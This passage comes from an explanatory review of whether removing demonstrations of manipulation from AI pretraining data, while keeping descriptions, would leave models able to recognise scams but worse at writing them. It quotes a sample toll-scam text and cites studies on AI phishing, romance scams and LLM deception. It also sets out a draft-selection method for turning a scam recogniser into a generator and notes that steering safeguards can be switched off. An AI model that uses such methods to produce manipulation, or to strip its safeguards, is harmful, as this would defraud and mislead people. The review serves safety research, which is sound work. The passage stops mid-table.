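# Keeping descriptions of manipulation while removing demonstrations of it from AI training data

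## What the proposal is and what it predicts

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, acquire their abilities from text that their developers select. Filtering by text type is a proposal to keep text that describes manipulation, such as fraud warnings, psychology textbooks and case reports, and remove text in which somebody carries it out, such as scam messages, coercive chat logs and manipulative dialogue. The hope is that the resulting model could still tell when a message is manipulative but would be worse at writing one. This rests on the hypothesis that models draw on descriptions to recognise manipulation and on demonstrations to perform it.

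### One tactic in three texts

False urgency is a mild and very common tactic. The manipulator invents a deadline so that the target acts before checking. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, explains on a web page for the public that scammers "want you to act before you have time to think" and may tell people on the phone not to hang up, to keep them from checking the story. The agency adds that honest businesses give people time to decide.

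A scammer used the same tactic in a text message that American drivers received in early 2025. Posing as a toll company, the sender claimed that the driver owed money and wrote, "Pay by March 31 to avoid additional fees or legal action." Both the debt and the deadline were fake. WTOP's *Did you get a text message saying you owe money for tolls?* (2025), a news report on the scam, quotes the message.

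A third text, the FBI's *Smishing Scam Regarding Debt for Road Toll Services* (2024), combines the two. The FBI issued this public warning about smishing (phishing by text message) after more than 2,000 complaints in about a month. It reproduces the scammer's message, with an outstanding toll of $12.51, a $50.00 late fee for not paying, and a link. In the surrounding text, the FBI explains that the link imitates a state toll service and advises people to check their account on the real website and delete the message.

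The FTC's page is a *description*, which is text that defines, explains, warns of, analyses or reports manipulation. The toll message is a *demonstration*, which is text in which someone manipulates in their own words, whether the case is real, fictional or quoted. The FBI's warning contains both, so it is a *mixed document*. Military Consumer, a US government site, warns of the same toll scam using only description. It tells readers that the text demands immediate payment, may show a dollar amount and includes a link, but it doesn't quote the message. A person learns much the same from either warning, but only the FBI's includes wording that someone could copy. The proposal depends on whether that difference affects a language model.

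*Manipulation* means influencing someone by deceiving them, exploiting a weakness or bypassing their judgement, rather than by giving them reasons. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, makes a similar distinction. In its account, rational persuasion offers evidence that the target can scrutinise, whereas manipulation circumvents or weakens the target's capacity to reason. The study treats deception as a special case of manipulation, but treats coercion, which forcibly narrows a person's options, as separate.

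Under this definition, a reader cannot always tell from a message's words whether it is manipulative. A real toll agency with a real deadline could send the March 31 sentence in good faith. Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, assembled 2,742 suspicious and ordinary messages. They labelled 802 of them "uncertain", meaning that even expert annotators could not classify them without further information, such as the sender's address.

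### Recognition, performance and propensity

*Recognition* is the ability to tell whether a message or conversation is manipulative and which tactic it uses. A model with this ability classifies the toll text as a scam and identifies the invented deadline. *Performance* is the ability to produce manipulation that works on its target when the model tries to. A fluent toll text that no driver falls for counts as poor performance. *Propensity* is how often a model manipulates without being asked to. For example, a gym's customer service assistant might tell customers, with no basis, that an offer ends tonight.

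*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, makes a similar distinction. It lists psychological manipulation among the dangerous capabilities that evaluators need to assess, and treats a system's propensity to use them as a separate question. One can change without the other. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), one kind of further training made models' lies more successful in control dialogues, with no clear change in how often the models lied when they had an incentive to. The study used only a few models and a modest number of runs, so it shows little more than that such a difference is possible.

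The proposal aims to lower a model's performance at manipulation. Removing demonstrations might also lower its propensity to manipulate, but a low propensity does little to protect against a fraudster who asks for a scam message.

### Where a filter enters training

A model learns most of what it knows in *pretraining*, the first and largest training stage. The developer feeds it an enormous body of text, called the corpus, and adjusts its internal parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, a model is trained on billions or trillions of examples at this stage, over weeks or months. The training objective treats the FTC's advice and the scammer's message the same way, as text to predict.

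*Post-training* then turns the pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example answers, and in reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the outputs it wants and penalises unwanted ones.

Data filtering usually comes first. The developer runs a keyword list or a classifier (a model that sorts documents into categories) over the corpus and removes whatever it flags. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI affects the models trained on it, used keyword rules that flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. It replaced the flagged documents with random samples from the rest, which kept the amount of training constant.

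Filters commonly target categories of content. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual material and personal data. Filtering by text type would instead divide documents on a single subject according to whether the writer is discussing manipulation or engaging in it.

### Why anyone would want the split

The same knowledge can help a model detect fraud or commit it. Topcuoglu and colleagues note that security companies already build language models into email gateways, browser extensions and fraud-monitoring dashboards. Their own tests suggest why these models are useful. BERT, a small Google model from 2018 that they trained to spot scams, correctly classified 59% of their test messages but only 39% of nearly 60,000 messages from a security company. Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model with no special training for the task, scored 61% on the first set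 and 60% on the second. Topcuoglu and colleagues attribute this consistency to knowledge from pretraining. Both models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, but if the explanation is right, a clumsy pretraining filter could remove some of the knowledge that made the larger model useful.

Good detectors of manipulation are also still scarce. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface that alerts people when a chatbot is manipulating them. The interface had direct access to the manipulative agent's choice of tactics, which isn't available outside the laboratory. Building a reliable classifier that works from the conversation alone is still an open problem, according to the paper.

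*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) compared phishing emails sent to 101 people. Recipients clicked the link in 54% of the emails that AI wrote unaided, 54% of those that human experts wrote, and 12% of stock scam emails. The researchers also tested language models as phishing detectors. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports a week-long experiment on romance scams in which participants complied with 46% of a language model's requests and 18% of a human operator's.

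Sometimes one system serves both uses. *ScamGPT-J* (2024) describes a model trained on entire scam conversations to predict the scammer's next message and help people spot the scam early. This defensive tool works by generating scam messages.

Filtering by text type is an attempt to avoid a trade-off in the more obvious approach, removing all text about manipulation, by choosing better what to remove. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the reasoning for removal, which is that a model trained on less unsafe text should learn fewer harmful capabilities. But the same documents often teach things a developer wants to keep. *DETER* (2026), which proposes an alternative to filtering, describes the resulting trade-off, in which removing more text removes more of the unwanted capability but also more of the wanted ones. BlueDot's introduction to data filtering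 raises the same worry about misinformation, since examples of it may help a model detect it, and suggests training versions with more and less harmful content to see which is safest.

### Two claims and four corpora

The hypothesis contains two claims, and either could be false while the other is true.

- **The recognition claim:** a model that learns from descriptions alone recognises manipulation about as well as a model that learns from descriptions and demonstrations together.
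- **The performance claim:** the model that learns from descriptions alone is substantially worse at performing manipulation.

If only the recognition claim holds, the filter neither helps nor hurts, because the model can still recognize scams and works out from the warnings how to write them. If only the performance claim holds, the developer gets a safer model but a worse fraud detector, which is the old trade-off again. If both fail, the model catches fewer scams but can still write them, which is worse than having no filter.

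One reason to doubt the hypothesis is that the same examples can teach a model both to recognise something and to produce it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates machine learning with a model trained on enough 19th-century romantic English verse, which can recognise new poems in that style and also write them. For the proposal to work, descriptions must teach a model to recognise manipulation without also teaching it to manipulate. The FTC's page might help a model recognise the toll text, since it names a feature (pressure to act immediately) that the model can look for. It is harder to judge whether the page would also help a model write the text. "Pressure them to act immediately" is an instruction of sorts, though it leaves out the plausible small sum, the official tone and the other details that persuade a driver to pay.

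A clean test would train four models with the same size, total amount of text and post-training, and vary only the manipulation-related text in their training data.

| Training corpus | Toll-scam material in it | Predicted recognition | Predicted performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of text | Warnings and scam messages | High | High |
| Descriptions only | Warnings, with any quoted messages cut out | High | Low |
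| Demonstrations only | Scam messages | Low | High |
| Neither | None | Low | Low |

"High" and "low" are relative to the other models in the table. Testing the proposal only requires comparing the model trained on both kinds of text with the model trained on descriptions alone, but the other two would help to explain the result. The model trained on neither kind is the baseline. If it recognises scams nearly as well as the others, then recognition comes from a general understanding of language and people rather than from the descriptions. If the descriptions-only model writes better scams than the baseline, the descriptions have taught it some ability to write them.

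The prediction about training on demonstrations alone is the least certain. By analogy with the poems, a model that has read thousands of scam messages should be able to tell a new one from an honest bill, even if it has never met the term "false urgency" and could not explain what is wrong. The strict hypothesis that recognition depends on descriptions may therefore be false even if the proposal is sound, because the proposal requires descriptions to be sufficient for recognition, not necessary for it.

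### Three kinds of description

Descriptions differ among themselves, and what a model learns may depend on which kind it reads.

Some descriptions are *reports of behaviour*, statements that a certain agent acts in a certain way. For example, Military Consumer's remark that scammers are posing as toll agencies "from coast to coast" conveys that the scam exists but very little about how to run it. When the agent is an AI system, a model may apply the report to itself. *Alignment Pretraining* argues that such text has a self-fulfilling effect, because discussion of AI in the training corpus changes how well the resulting model is aligned with what people intend. This effect is on the model's propensities, and it could occur without any change in skill.

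*Accounts of mechanism* explain why a tactic works. The Federal Reserve's *Unpaid Toll Scam*, a fact sheet for the payments industry, explains other tactics besides the invented deadline. Threats to suspend a licence play on the victim's fear. The sum is as low as a normal toll, so victims are less suspicious, and some who do suspect a scam pay anyway to avoid trouble. These accounts seem the most likely of all descriptions to teach a model to use the tactic, because explaining why a small sum works also gives a reason to ask for one.

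*Advice on detection* lists signs that help readers spot the tactic. For example, the FCC, the US communications regulator, mentions international sender numbers, greetings such as "Dear Customer" and requests for payment by gift card, and notes that toll operators do not usually text people about overdue accounts. Someone who wants to use the tactic can also read such advice as a list of mistakes to avoid.

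Topcuoglu and colleagues found slight evidence that advice on detecting scams can help a model. When they added a list of twelve common signs of a scam to the prompt, the accuracy of the small Llama 3.1 8B rose from 50% to 57%. Llama 3.1 70B went from 61% to 63% with the list, and to 65% when it got ten labelled messages instead. The two OpenAI models that had scored best without help did slightly worse with the list. These results don't show what descriptions or demonstrations of manipulation would do in training, because the researchers changed only the prompt, and the models had very probably been trained on many warnings and scams already.

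### No direct test so far

Searches of the research literature and the web in December 2026 found no published experiment that trains models on descriptions of manipulation, with demonstrations removed, and then measures both recognition and performance of manipulation. The evidence therefore has to come from related research, which applies imperfectly to this proposal.

The nearest large experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which filtered text related to biological threats out of pretraining data. The resulting models lacked the dangerous knowledge and resisted later attempts to train it back in. The researchers also ask why filtering seems to give lasting protection against unwanted scientific knowledge, when other teams who filtered out toxic or generally harmful text did not get the same protection against toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. This contrast weakens the case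 for the present proposal, which would remove examples of the behaviour but keep the knowledge, the kind of content for which filtering has had its most encouraging result. Manipulation may not follow the pattern of toxicity, however, since writing a scam that works takes much more skill than writing an insult.

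## What theory says about learning to recognise and learning to perform

The case for the hypothesis starts from the penalty for a bad prediction in pretraining. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a token that the model gave an even chance costs 0.69, and one that it gave a 1% chance costs 4.6. To lower the average penalty, the model has to get better at whatever helps to predict the text in its corpus. The rest of the argument needs five premises:

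1. Training on one kind of text makes a model better at continuing text of that kind.
2. To continue a description of manipulation, a model has to predict an explanation, whereas to continue a demonstration it has to predict the manipulator's next line.
3. A model that can explain manipulation can also recognise it in messages it has never seen.
4. A model that can explain manipulation cannot, for that reason alone, write manipulation that works.
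5. Nothing else in training teaches what the demonstrations would have taught.

The first two premises are fairly safe. A model predicts the FTC's advice about pressure better if its parameters capture why pressure works, and it predicts the toll scam text better if they capture how scammers phrase a threat. *Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025) separates instructions from their execution in a similar way. It finds that training a model to predict an instruction does not by itself reward the model for learning to carry it out, although the rest of the training data can lead the model to learn this.

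Learning to recognise manipulation and learning to perform it overlap. Demonstrations reward recognition too, because working out from the first three messages of a romance scam that the sender is a scammer helps a model predict the fourth. Documents that mix demonstration with description reward both abilities. When the FBI's warning reproduces the toll message, the model practises producing a scam, and when the warning goes on to explain the fake link, the model practises diagnosing a message it has just read. Few things in ordinary text come closer to recognition practice, and a filter that cuts out quoted messages would remove this practice.

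Most of the dispute is about the premises on recognition and performance. Continuing an article about scams is a different task from both labelling a scam message and writing one. The hypothesis holds only if what a model learns from explanations carries over to labelling but not to writing. Any general reason to expect little carry-over therefore supports the claim about performance but undermines the claim about recognition. The final premise has to be tested empirically because it depends on the rest of the corpus and on post-training.

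### Knowing that and knowing how

Philosophers have long argued about a similar gap in people between knowing facts and having a skill. Gilbert Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argued that no amount of factual knowledge is enough to give someone a skill. In his example, a good chess player teaches a bad one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The bad player memorises them and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Advice on when to use each maxim only gives him more maxims to apply. Ryle's examples of skills also include persuading juries, which is close to manipulation. If he was right, a model could learn every fraud warning ever published and still write poor scams.

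Ryle's account of recognition is much less helpful to the hypothesis. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he says that a spectator who can't play chess sees the moves but can't tell the clever ones from the stupid ones. He concludes that the ability to appreciate a performance is "one in type with the capacity to execute it". On this view, spotting a scam and writing one use the same competence, so descriptions that don't teach a model to write scams shouldn't teach it to spot them either.

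Ryle added that appreciating takes less competence than doing, which is why a good drama critic may be a poor playwright. This is consistent with the hypothesis, because descriptions might teach a model enough to judge scams but too little to write good ones. But a drama critic has seen many plays, and the filtered model is more like someone who has only read reviews. Ryle also observed that a sailor boy may tie knots well, and notice badly tied ones, without being able to say how to tie them. If the same is true of fraud experts, their warnings leave out some of what they use to recognise fraud.

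Ryle's opponents, the intellectualists, hold that knowing how to do something is a kind of factual knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes an obvious difficulty for this view. A swimming instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully tells a pupil, "You could swim that way too." The pupil now knows this fact but may still not know how to swim. Many intellectualists reply that the pupil has to grasp the fact in a practical form. One of them, Pavese, compares this form to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps that the system can already execute.

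Pavese's comparison implies that the premise about performance depends on what else the model can do. The pupil cannot yet make the movements of swimming, but a language model trained on ordinary documents can already write in an official tone, invent a plausible sum and name a date. The Federal Reserve's explanation of the toll scam therefore comes close to a program whose steps the model can execute. A week-long romance scam is harder to reduce to steps because much of the skill is in judging which move to make next, as in chess. The hypothesis is therefore more plausible for long, adaptive manipulation than for a single text message.

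### Knowledge that a model stores but cannot use

Ryle and his critics were writing about people, but two sets of experiments show that language models can also learn information in one form without being able to use it in another. Neither study concerns manipulation. Both mainly use invented facts, so that the models could not rely on anything they had read elsewhere.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 made-up people. They then trained the models to answer questions about some of these people and tested them on others, whose biographies were also in the training data. The models could state almost anyone's birth date or university major. But after training on 50,000 people, they correctly judged whether one person's major ranked above another's on a fixed scale only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.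 When the models first wrote out the two majors, accuracy rose above 99%. Training them to write out the majors made almost no difference when they later had to answer directly.

The models also failed to work backwards from details to names. The biographies gave a person's name first and the details afterwards. When Allen-Zhu and Li supplied all the details and asked for the name, accuracy was close to zero unless some of the training text had put details before the name. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, showed a similar asymmetry when given sentences from *Pride and Prejudice*, producing the next sentence correctly 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time.

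Recognition is also a classification task, so a model might know every warning sign of a scam and still misjudge a message if it has to answer immediately. The parallel is loose, because the message is in the prompt and only the warning signs have to come from memory. The order of the training text may also matter. A textbook entry usually runs from the name of a tactic to its features, whereas recognition runs from the features to the name. A request for a message that uses false urgency also runs from name to features. If the asymmetry carries over, textbook definitions would help performance more than recognition, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Advice on detection should help recognition more, since it often gives the sign before the verdict.

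Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset with putting the same dataset in its prompt. One dataset contained one-sentence descriptions of fictional celebrities. After fine-tuning on sentences that began with the name, the model almost never picked the right name for a description. With the whole dataset in the prompt, it was nearly always right.

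Other tests showed a smaller gap. Lampinen and colleagues also wrote 2,200 short encyclopedia-style articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. Many facts in these articles supported one another, and the model had some success at reversing them after fine-tuning alone. On some questions, a smaller version of Gemini did better after fine-tuning than with the material in its prompt. The researchers improved the fine-tuning results throughout by having a model write out what followed from the training material and adding these inferences to the fine-tuning data. In many cases the fine-tuned model then did better than the one with the original material in its prompt.

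*Latent learning* (2025) offers a possible explanation, drawn from research on animal memory. It suggests that slow learning may stay tied to the task or format of the original experience, while recalling a particular experience allows more flexible use of it. For a language model, slow learning corresponds to training, and recall corresponds to having the relevant text in the prompt.

These failures give the proposal less protection than they first seem to, because the same methods overcome them for both recognition and performance. A model that reasons in writing before it answers, as leading models now do, can list the signs of a scam and then either check a message against them or write a message that has them. A user can also paste the Federal Reserve's fact sheet into the prompt, regardless of what the filter removed from the corpus.

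Repetition in the corpus may also help both abilities. Allen-Zhu and Li report that models trained on one biography per person later answered 9.7% of simple factual questions correctly, compared with 96.6% for models trained on five reworded and reshuffled versions. Public warnings about common scams already exist in many wordings. This evidence doesn't show whether a model can learn a skill like persuasion from a stated rule. Lampinen and colleagues tested one procedure, an invented operation similar to the derivative in calculus, but they taught it through worked examples.

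### Whether descriptions convey how often a cue occurs

Recognition also depends on frequencies, which warnings seldom give. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 1% of messages are manipulative, and that a threatening deadline appears in 70% of manipulative messages and 20% of honest ones. Among 10,000 messages, 100 are manipulative and 9,900 are honest. The deadline appears in 70 of the manipulative messages and 1,980 of the honest ones, so the probability that a message with a deadline is manipulative is

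70 / (70 + 1,980) ≈ 3%.

A model that flagged every such message would be wrong about 97% of the time. Now suppose a combination of cues, such as a deadline, an overseas number and an unfamiliar web address, appears in 40% of manipulative messages and 0.2% of honest ones.

| What the message contains | Manipulative messages (of 100) | Honest messages (of 9,900) | Probability that it is manipulative |
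|---|---|---|---|
| A threatening deadline | 70 | 1,980 | About 3% |
| The combination of cues | 40 | About 20 | About 67% |

Fewer manipulative messages contain the combination than contain the deadline, but the combination is far stronger evidence of manipulation because honest senders hardly ever produce it. Warnings tend to list cues one at a time. For example, "Scammers create a sense of urgency" suggests that urgency is common in scams but doesn't indicate how common it is in other messages.

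Multiplying the frequencies of individual cues would overstate how strongly a combination of them indicates manipulation. If four cues each had the deadline's frequencies and occurred independently, all four would appear together in 24% of manipulative messages and 0.16% of honest ones, and a message with all four would have about a 60% probability of being manipulative. But cues in honest messages are not independent. A genuine toll bill, for example, has a sum, a deadline and a link because bills usually include all three. A model therefore needs another way to learn which combinations honest senders avoid.

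It can learn this from honest messages, which the filter leaves in the corpus. Only the frequency among manipulative messages then has to come from descriptions, and a rough estimate may be enough. If the model used 20% instead of 40%, it would put the probability at 50% instead of 67%. If it used 60%, it would put the probability at 75%. An error about honest messages could distort the result more. If the model estimated that 2% of them contained the combination, instead of 0.2%, the probability would fall to 17%. A filter could cause this kind of error by misclassifying genuine bills as scams and deleting them. Some descriptions also help the model estimate frequencies among honest messages, such as the FCC's remark that toll operators do not usually text people about overdue accounts.

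If 30% of the messages in a fraud team's queue were manipulative, the deadline alone would raise the probability that a message was manipulative to 60%. So descriptions may be enough to sort messages that people already find suspicious, but not to screen everyone's mail.

Descriptions are least likely to be enough for recognising patterns that nobody has put into words. The timing of a romance scammer's messages, or the way the requests grow, may distinguish the conversation from an honest courtship even if no warning mentions it. A writer cannot describe a pattern they have not noticed, but a model could learn it from many examples.

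### Turning a recogniser into a writer

Even if descriptions teach a model only to recognise manipulation, it may be able to produce manipulation by writing many drafts and keeping those it recognises as manipulative. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it writes 1,000 drafts, of which 2% are manipulative, and that it flags as manipulative 80% of those and 5% of the rest. It would then keep 16 manipulative drafts and 49 others, raising the manipulative share from 2% to about 25%.

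Selection has raised the share twelvefold and requires about 15 drafts for each one flagged, which a machine can easily produce. Running the same recogniser again would add little, because it would probably repeat its mistakes on the same drafts. But someone could fine-tune the model on the flagged drafts, generate a new batch and select again, and the starting share might rise with each round.

However, selection can only pick from drafts the model is able to write. If none of the 1,000 drafts were manipulative, the recogniser would still flag 50 of them, all wrongly. A defender of the proposal can therefore argue that filtering limits the supply of manipulative drafts, and that sorting cannot make up for this. The argument depends on why such drafts are rare. If the model lacks the skill, selection has few manipulative drafts to choose from, but if it has the skill and a low propensity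 to use it, a direct request may raise their share without any selection.

A recogniser may label a text manipulative even if the text would not fool anyone. Suppose that only two of the 20 manipulative drafts would fool a reader. Even if the recogniser caught both, they would make up only 3% of the flagged drafts. It might well miss them, since subtle manipulation is harder to spot and probably more likely to succeed. A model may also be worse at judging text than at writing it. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) reports that language models often matched or beat people at producing answers but did worse than people at picking the right answer from a list.

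A fraudster who wants effective messages therefore needs a way to measure which ones work, such as a record of which messages people answered. This is easy to collect for toll texts, which cost little to send and get a quick response. It is much harder for a romance scam, where the outcome may take weeks and the fraudster cannot tell from it which of several hundred messages made the difference.

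## Pretraining experiments that removed harmful text

Four studies relevant to the proposal trained models from scratch on corpora containing different amounts of harmful text. None of them examined manipulation or sorted text by whether it describes a behaviour or demonstrates it. Three dealt with toxic or generally harmful text and found that removing it has drawbacks. The fourth dealt with medical knowledge and found filtering very effective.

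### Toxicity filters of increasing strictness

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) provided the starting point for this research in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards, and changed one aspect of the corpus at a time, such as its age, sources or filters.

The toxicity filters used Perspective, a Google tool that scores text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be profane, insulting, threatening or hostile to a group of people. Each filter removed every document that scored above its threshold, and the five thresholds ranged from 0.95 (lenient) to 0.3 (strict). An inverse filter removed the documents with the lowest scores, which left a more toxic corpus.

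To test recognition, the researchers fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of offensive and harmless messages, then tested it on new ones. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random offensive message above a random harmless one, so 50% is chance. To test generation, they gave each model the opening words of a text without any fine-tuning, sampled 25 or 50 continuations, and measured how often Perspective rated them toxic.

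The summary scores are average percentage changes relative to the model trained on the whole corpus. For example, the strictest filter on C4, a corpus of cleaned web pages, lowered the four recognition results from 91.2 to 89.4, 91.1 to 90.2, 89.0 to 82.1 and 84.2 to 75.6. These are falls of about 2%, 1%, 8% and 10%, which average 5.2%.

| Filter on C4 | Corpus kept | Change in recognition | Change in toxic generation |
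|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse (removes the least toxic text) | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Removes scores above 0.95 | 98% | −0.7% | 0.0% |
| Removes scores above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Removes scores above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Removes scores above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Removes scores above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

Recognition and toxic generation both fell as the filter became stricter, and the inverse filter produced the best recognition. The same happened with the Pile, a corpus built from 22 sources, where the strictest filter lowered recognition by 2.7% and toxic generation by 31.1%. When Longpre and colleagues used a different filter to discard 54% of C4 as low-quality, recognition rose by 1.8%, so having less text does not explain the weaker recognition.

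The percentage changes in the table make the loss of recognition look small, because a model that guesses already scores 50. The filter at 0.5 cut toxic generation by about a third and recognition by less than 2%, which may make the results seem more favourable to the proposal than they are. On the hardest of the four tests, the strictest filter cut the model's margin above chance by a quarter, from 34.2 points to 25.6.

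The generation test also measures how often a model becomes abusive when it continues a text, not how well it can write abusive text. The 52% fall therefore gives little evidence of how much a similar filter would hinder a fraudster who asks for a scam.

The recognition test also doesn't show what a model can recognise from descriptions alone, because Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model on labelled offensive messages, which restored some of the demonstrations that the filter had removed. The results instead show how well each corpus prepared a model to learn from examples. The filtered models did fairly well at this, which is useful information for a security company that plans to fine-tune its own fraud detector.

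The filter also did not separate descriptions of toxicity from demonstrations of it. Perspective scores a document's language, so a history of segregation that quotes racist speeches may score as high as the speeches. Removing documents like this may account for some of the lost ability to recognize toxicity, and filtering by text type would try to keep them.

### Removing one source at a time

Longpre and colleagues also trained models on the Pile with one group of sources left out. Of the early experiments, this comes closest to testing the effect of text type, because encyclopedias mostly describe abuse, while novels and websites often contain examples of it.

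| Source removed | Share of the Pile | Change in recognition | Change in toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic papers | 12.9% | 0.0% | −1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | −0.4% | +4.2% |
| Books | 6.9% | −1.3% | −6.2% |
| OpenWeb (pages that Reddit users recommended) | 6.9% | −1.5% | −5.2% |
| Common Crawl (general web pages) | 26.9% | −1.9% | −2.1% |
| Social (chat logs, emails, subtitles) | 1.2% | +0.1% | +0.4% |

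If models learned to recognize abuse from descriptions and to generate it from demonstrations, removing a descriptive source should lower recognition, and removing a source full of abuse should lower generation. The Wikipedia result weakly fits this pattern. Without Wikipedia, recognition fell slightly and toxic generation rose, perhaps because neutral accounts of abuse had helped the model identify it and had made the model's own language less toxic. The results for Books and OpenWeb don't fit, because removing either one lowered both recognition and toxic generation.

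The comparison confounds text type with source and size. The academic papers are mostly in mathematics, computer science, physics and philosophy, which rarely discuss abuse, so removing them removed few descriptions of it. Books had the most toxic language of any source, but a novel that portrays a bully usually shows how the bullying affects the victim too. Common Crawl is four times the size of Books, and the social sources may be too small to have a measurable effect.

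Many of the differences could also be due to chance, because they are small and Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once. They list results for unfiltered C4 in two places, and by their formula the two sets of figures differ by about 4.5% in toxic generation, which is as large as the effect of removing Wikipedia. Nearly all of this gap comes from a test of bias against social groups. Only 3% to 5% of the unfiltered models' responses on that test were toxic, so a change of half a percentage point is a large relative change. The same test accounts for most of the fall in toxic generation after removing Books.

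Based on these results, Longpre and colleagues advise developers to prioritize recognizing toxic text during pretraining and to curb toxic output afterwards. Filtering by text type is nearly the opposite approach, since it would remove the demonstrations before pretraining.

### Adding abuse, then suppressing it

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested that advice in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained Olmo-1B, a small open model, on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant, raised 4chan's share from 0% to 25% in five-point steps, and trained two models at each step. 4chan posts are mostly abuse rather than discussion of abuse, so adding them comes closer to varying only demonstrations than using a toxicity filter does.

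Their reason for expecting a benefit concerns how a model stores concepts. A model represents many concepts as directions in the space of its internal activations, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept *i* as

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)| over all other concepts j,

where v(i) is a vector of length 1 that points in the concept's direction. A value of 0 means that the concept overlaps with no other, and a value of 1 means that it lies along the same line as another. In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, rare features were the most entangled, and they became less so as the researchers added data about them. If toxicity is rare in a filtered corpus, the model may therefore store it mixed up with unrelated concepts, which would make it harder to detect and to suppress.

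The larger models roughly matched this prediction. Detection of toxic text improved steadily as the share of 4chan data rose. Li and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell toxic statements from harmless ones. The probes were on average 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points more accurate in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the model trained on none.

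C4 contains little abuse but many news and reference pages, so the model trained on C4 alone somewhat resembles one trained only on descriptions. On that reading, adding a large body of demonstrations improved the average probe by only about a point, which is compatible with the recognition claim. But probes on one group of components in the 4chan model became especially accurate, which the average doesn't show. The probes also learned from labelled examples, as Longpre and colleagues' models did.

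The bigger difference appeared when Li and colleagues tried to suppress toxic output with steering, which shifts a model's activations away from the toxic direction as it writes. The table gives average toxicity on a scale of 0 to 100 for two standard sets of prompts. It also gives the loss on ordinary web text, which is the prediction error that pretraining reduces.

| Corpus | Steering | Toxicity (ToxiGen prompts) | Toxicity (RealToxicityPrompts) | Loss |
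|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| With 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| With 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| With 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the C4 model, but weak steering made it less toxic, with almost no increase in loss. Strong steering raised the loss to 3.23, which corresponds to giving the correct token a typical probability of about 4%, down from 7%.

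The advantage was largest with 10% 4chan data and shrank at higher proportions. It also appeared after direct preference optimisation, a common kind of post-training that uses pairs of better and worse answers. Toxicity on the ToxiGen prompts was then 38.9 for the C4 model and 27.5 for the model with 10% 4chan data. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the two models differed by less than two points.

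If manipulation behaves like toxicity, this is a serious objection to removing demonstrations as a way to lower a model's propensity to manipulate. The objection to the performance claim is weaker. Steering hides an ability without removing it, so someone who downloads the model can switch the steering off and be left with the more toxic of the two models. Even with strong steering, an automated attack succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model, compared with 46% against the C4 model. Without steering, it succeeded about 80% of the time against both.

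### Rewriting harmful text as explanation

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) came closest to replacing demonstrations with descriptions. They had a language model rewrite harmful text as explanation or warning rather than deleting it, a method called *recontextualisation*. A classifier first scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). Llama 3.1 8B then rewrote unsafe pages in a dozen formats, including podcasts and classroom lectures, with instructions to keep the facts and explain the risks.

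One of their examples rewrites a web page that describes, in a few flat sentences, a postcard photograph of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynching was and why people did it. The original page was already a description, so the rewriting only added context and moral judgement. The same method would change the toll message more, because it would replace the scam text with a lesson about scams.

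For the most harmful pages, Maini and colleagues generated conversations in which a user asks for something harmful, such as help with fraud, and an assistant refuses and explains why. They also turned these conversations into articles about ethics.

They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different combinations of this material and gave them all the same safety post-training, after which the models complied with almost no harmful requests. Then they fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems. Harmless fine-tuning like this tends to weaken safety training, so it exposes differences that post-training had hidden. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the models complied with after this fine-tuning.

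| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
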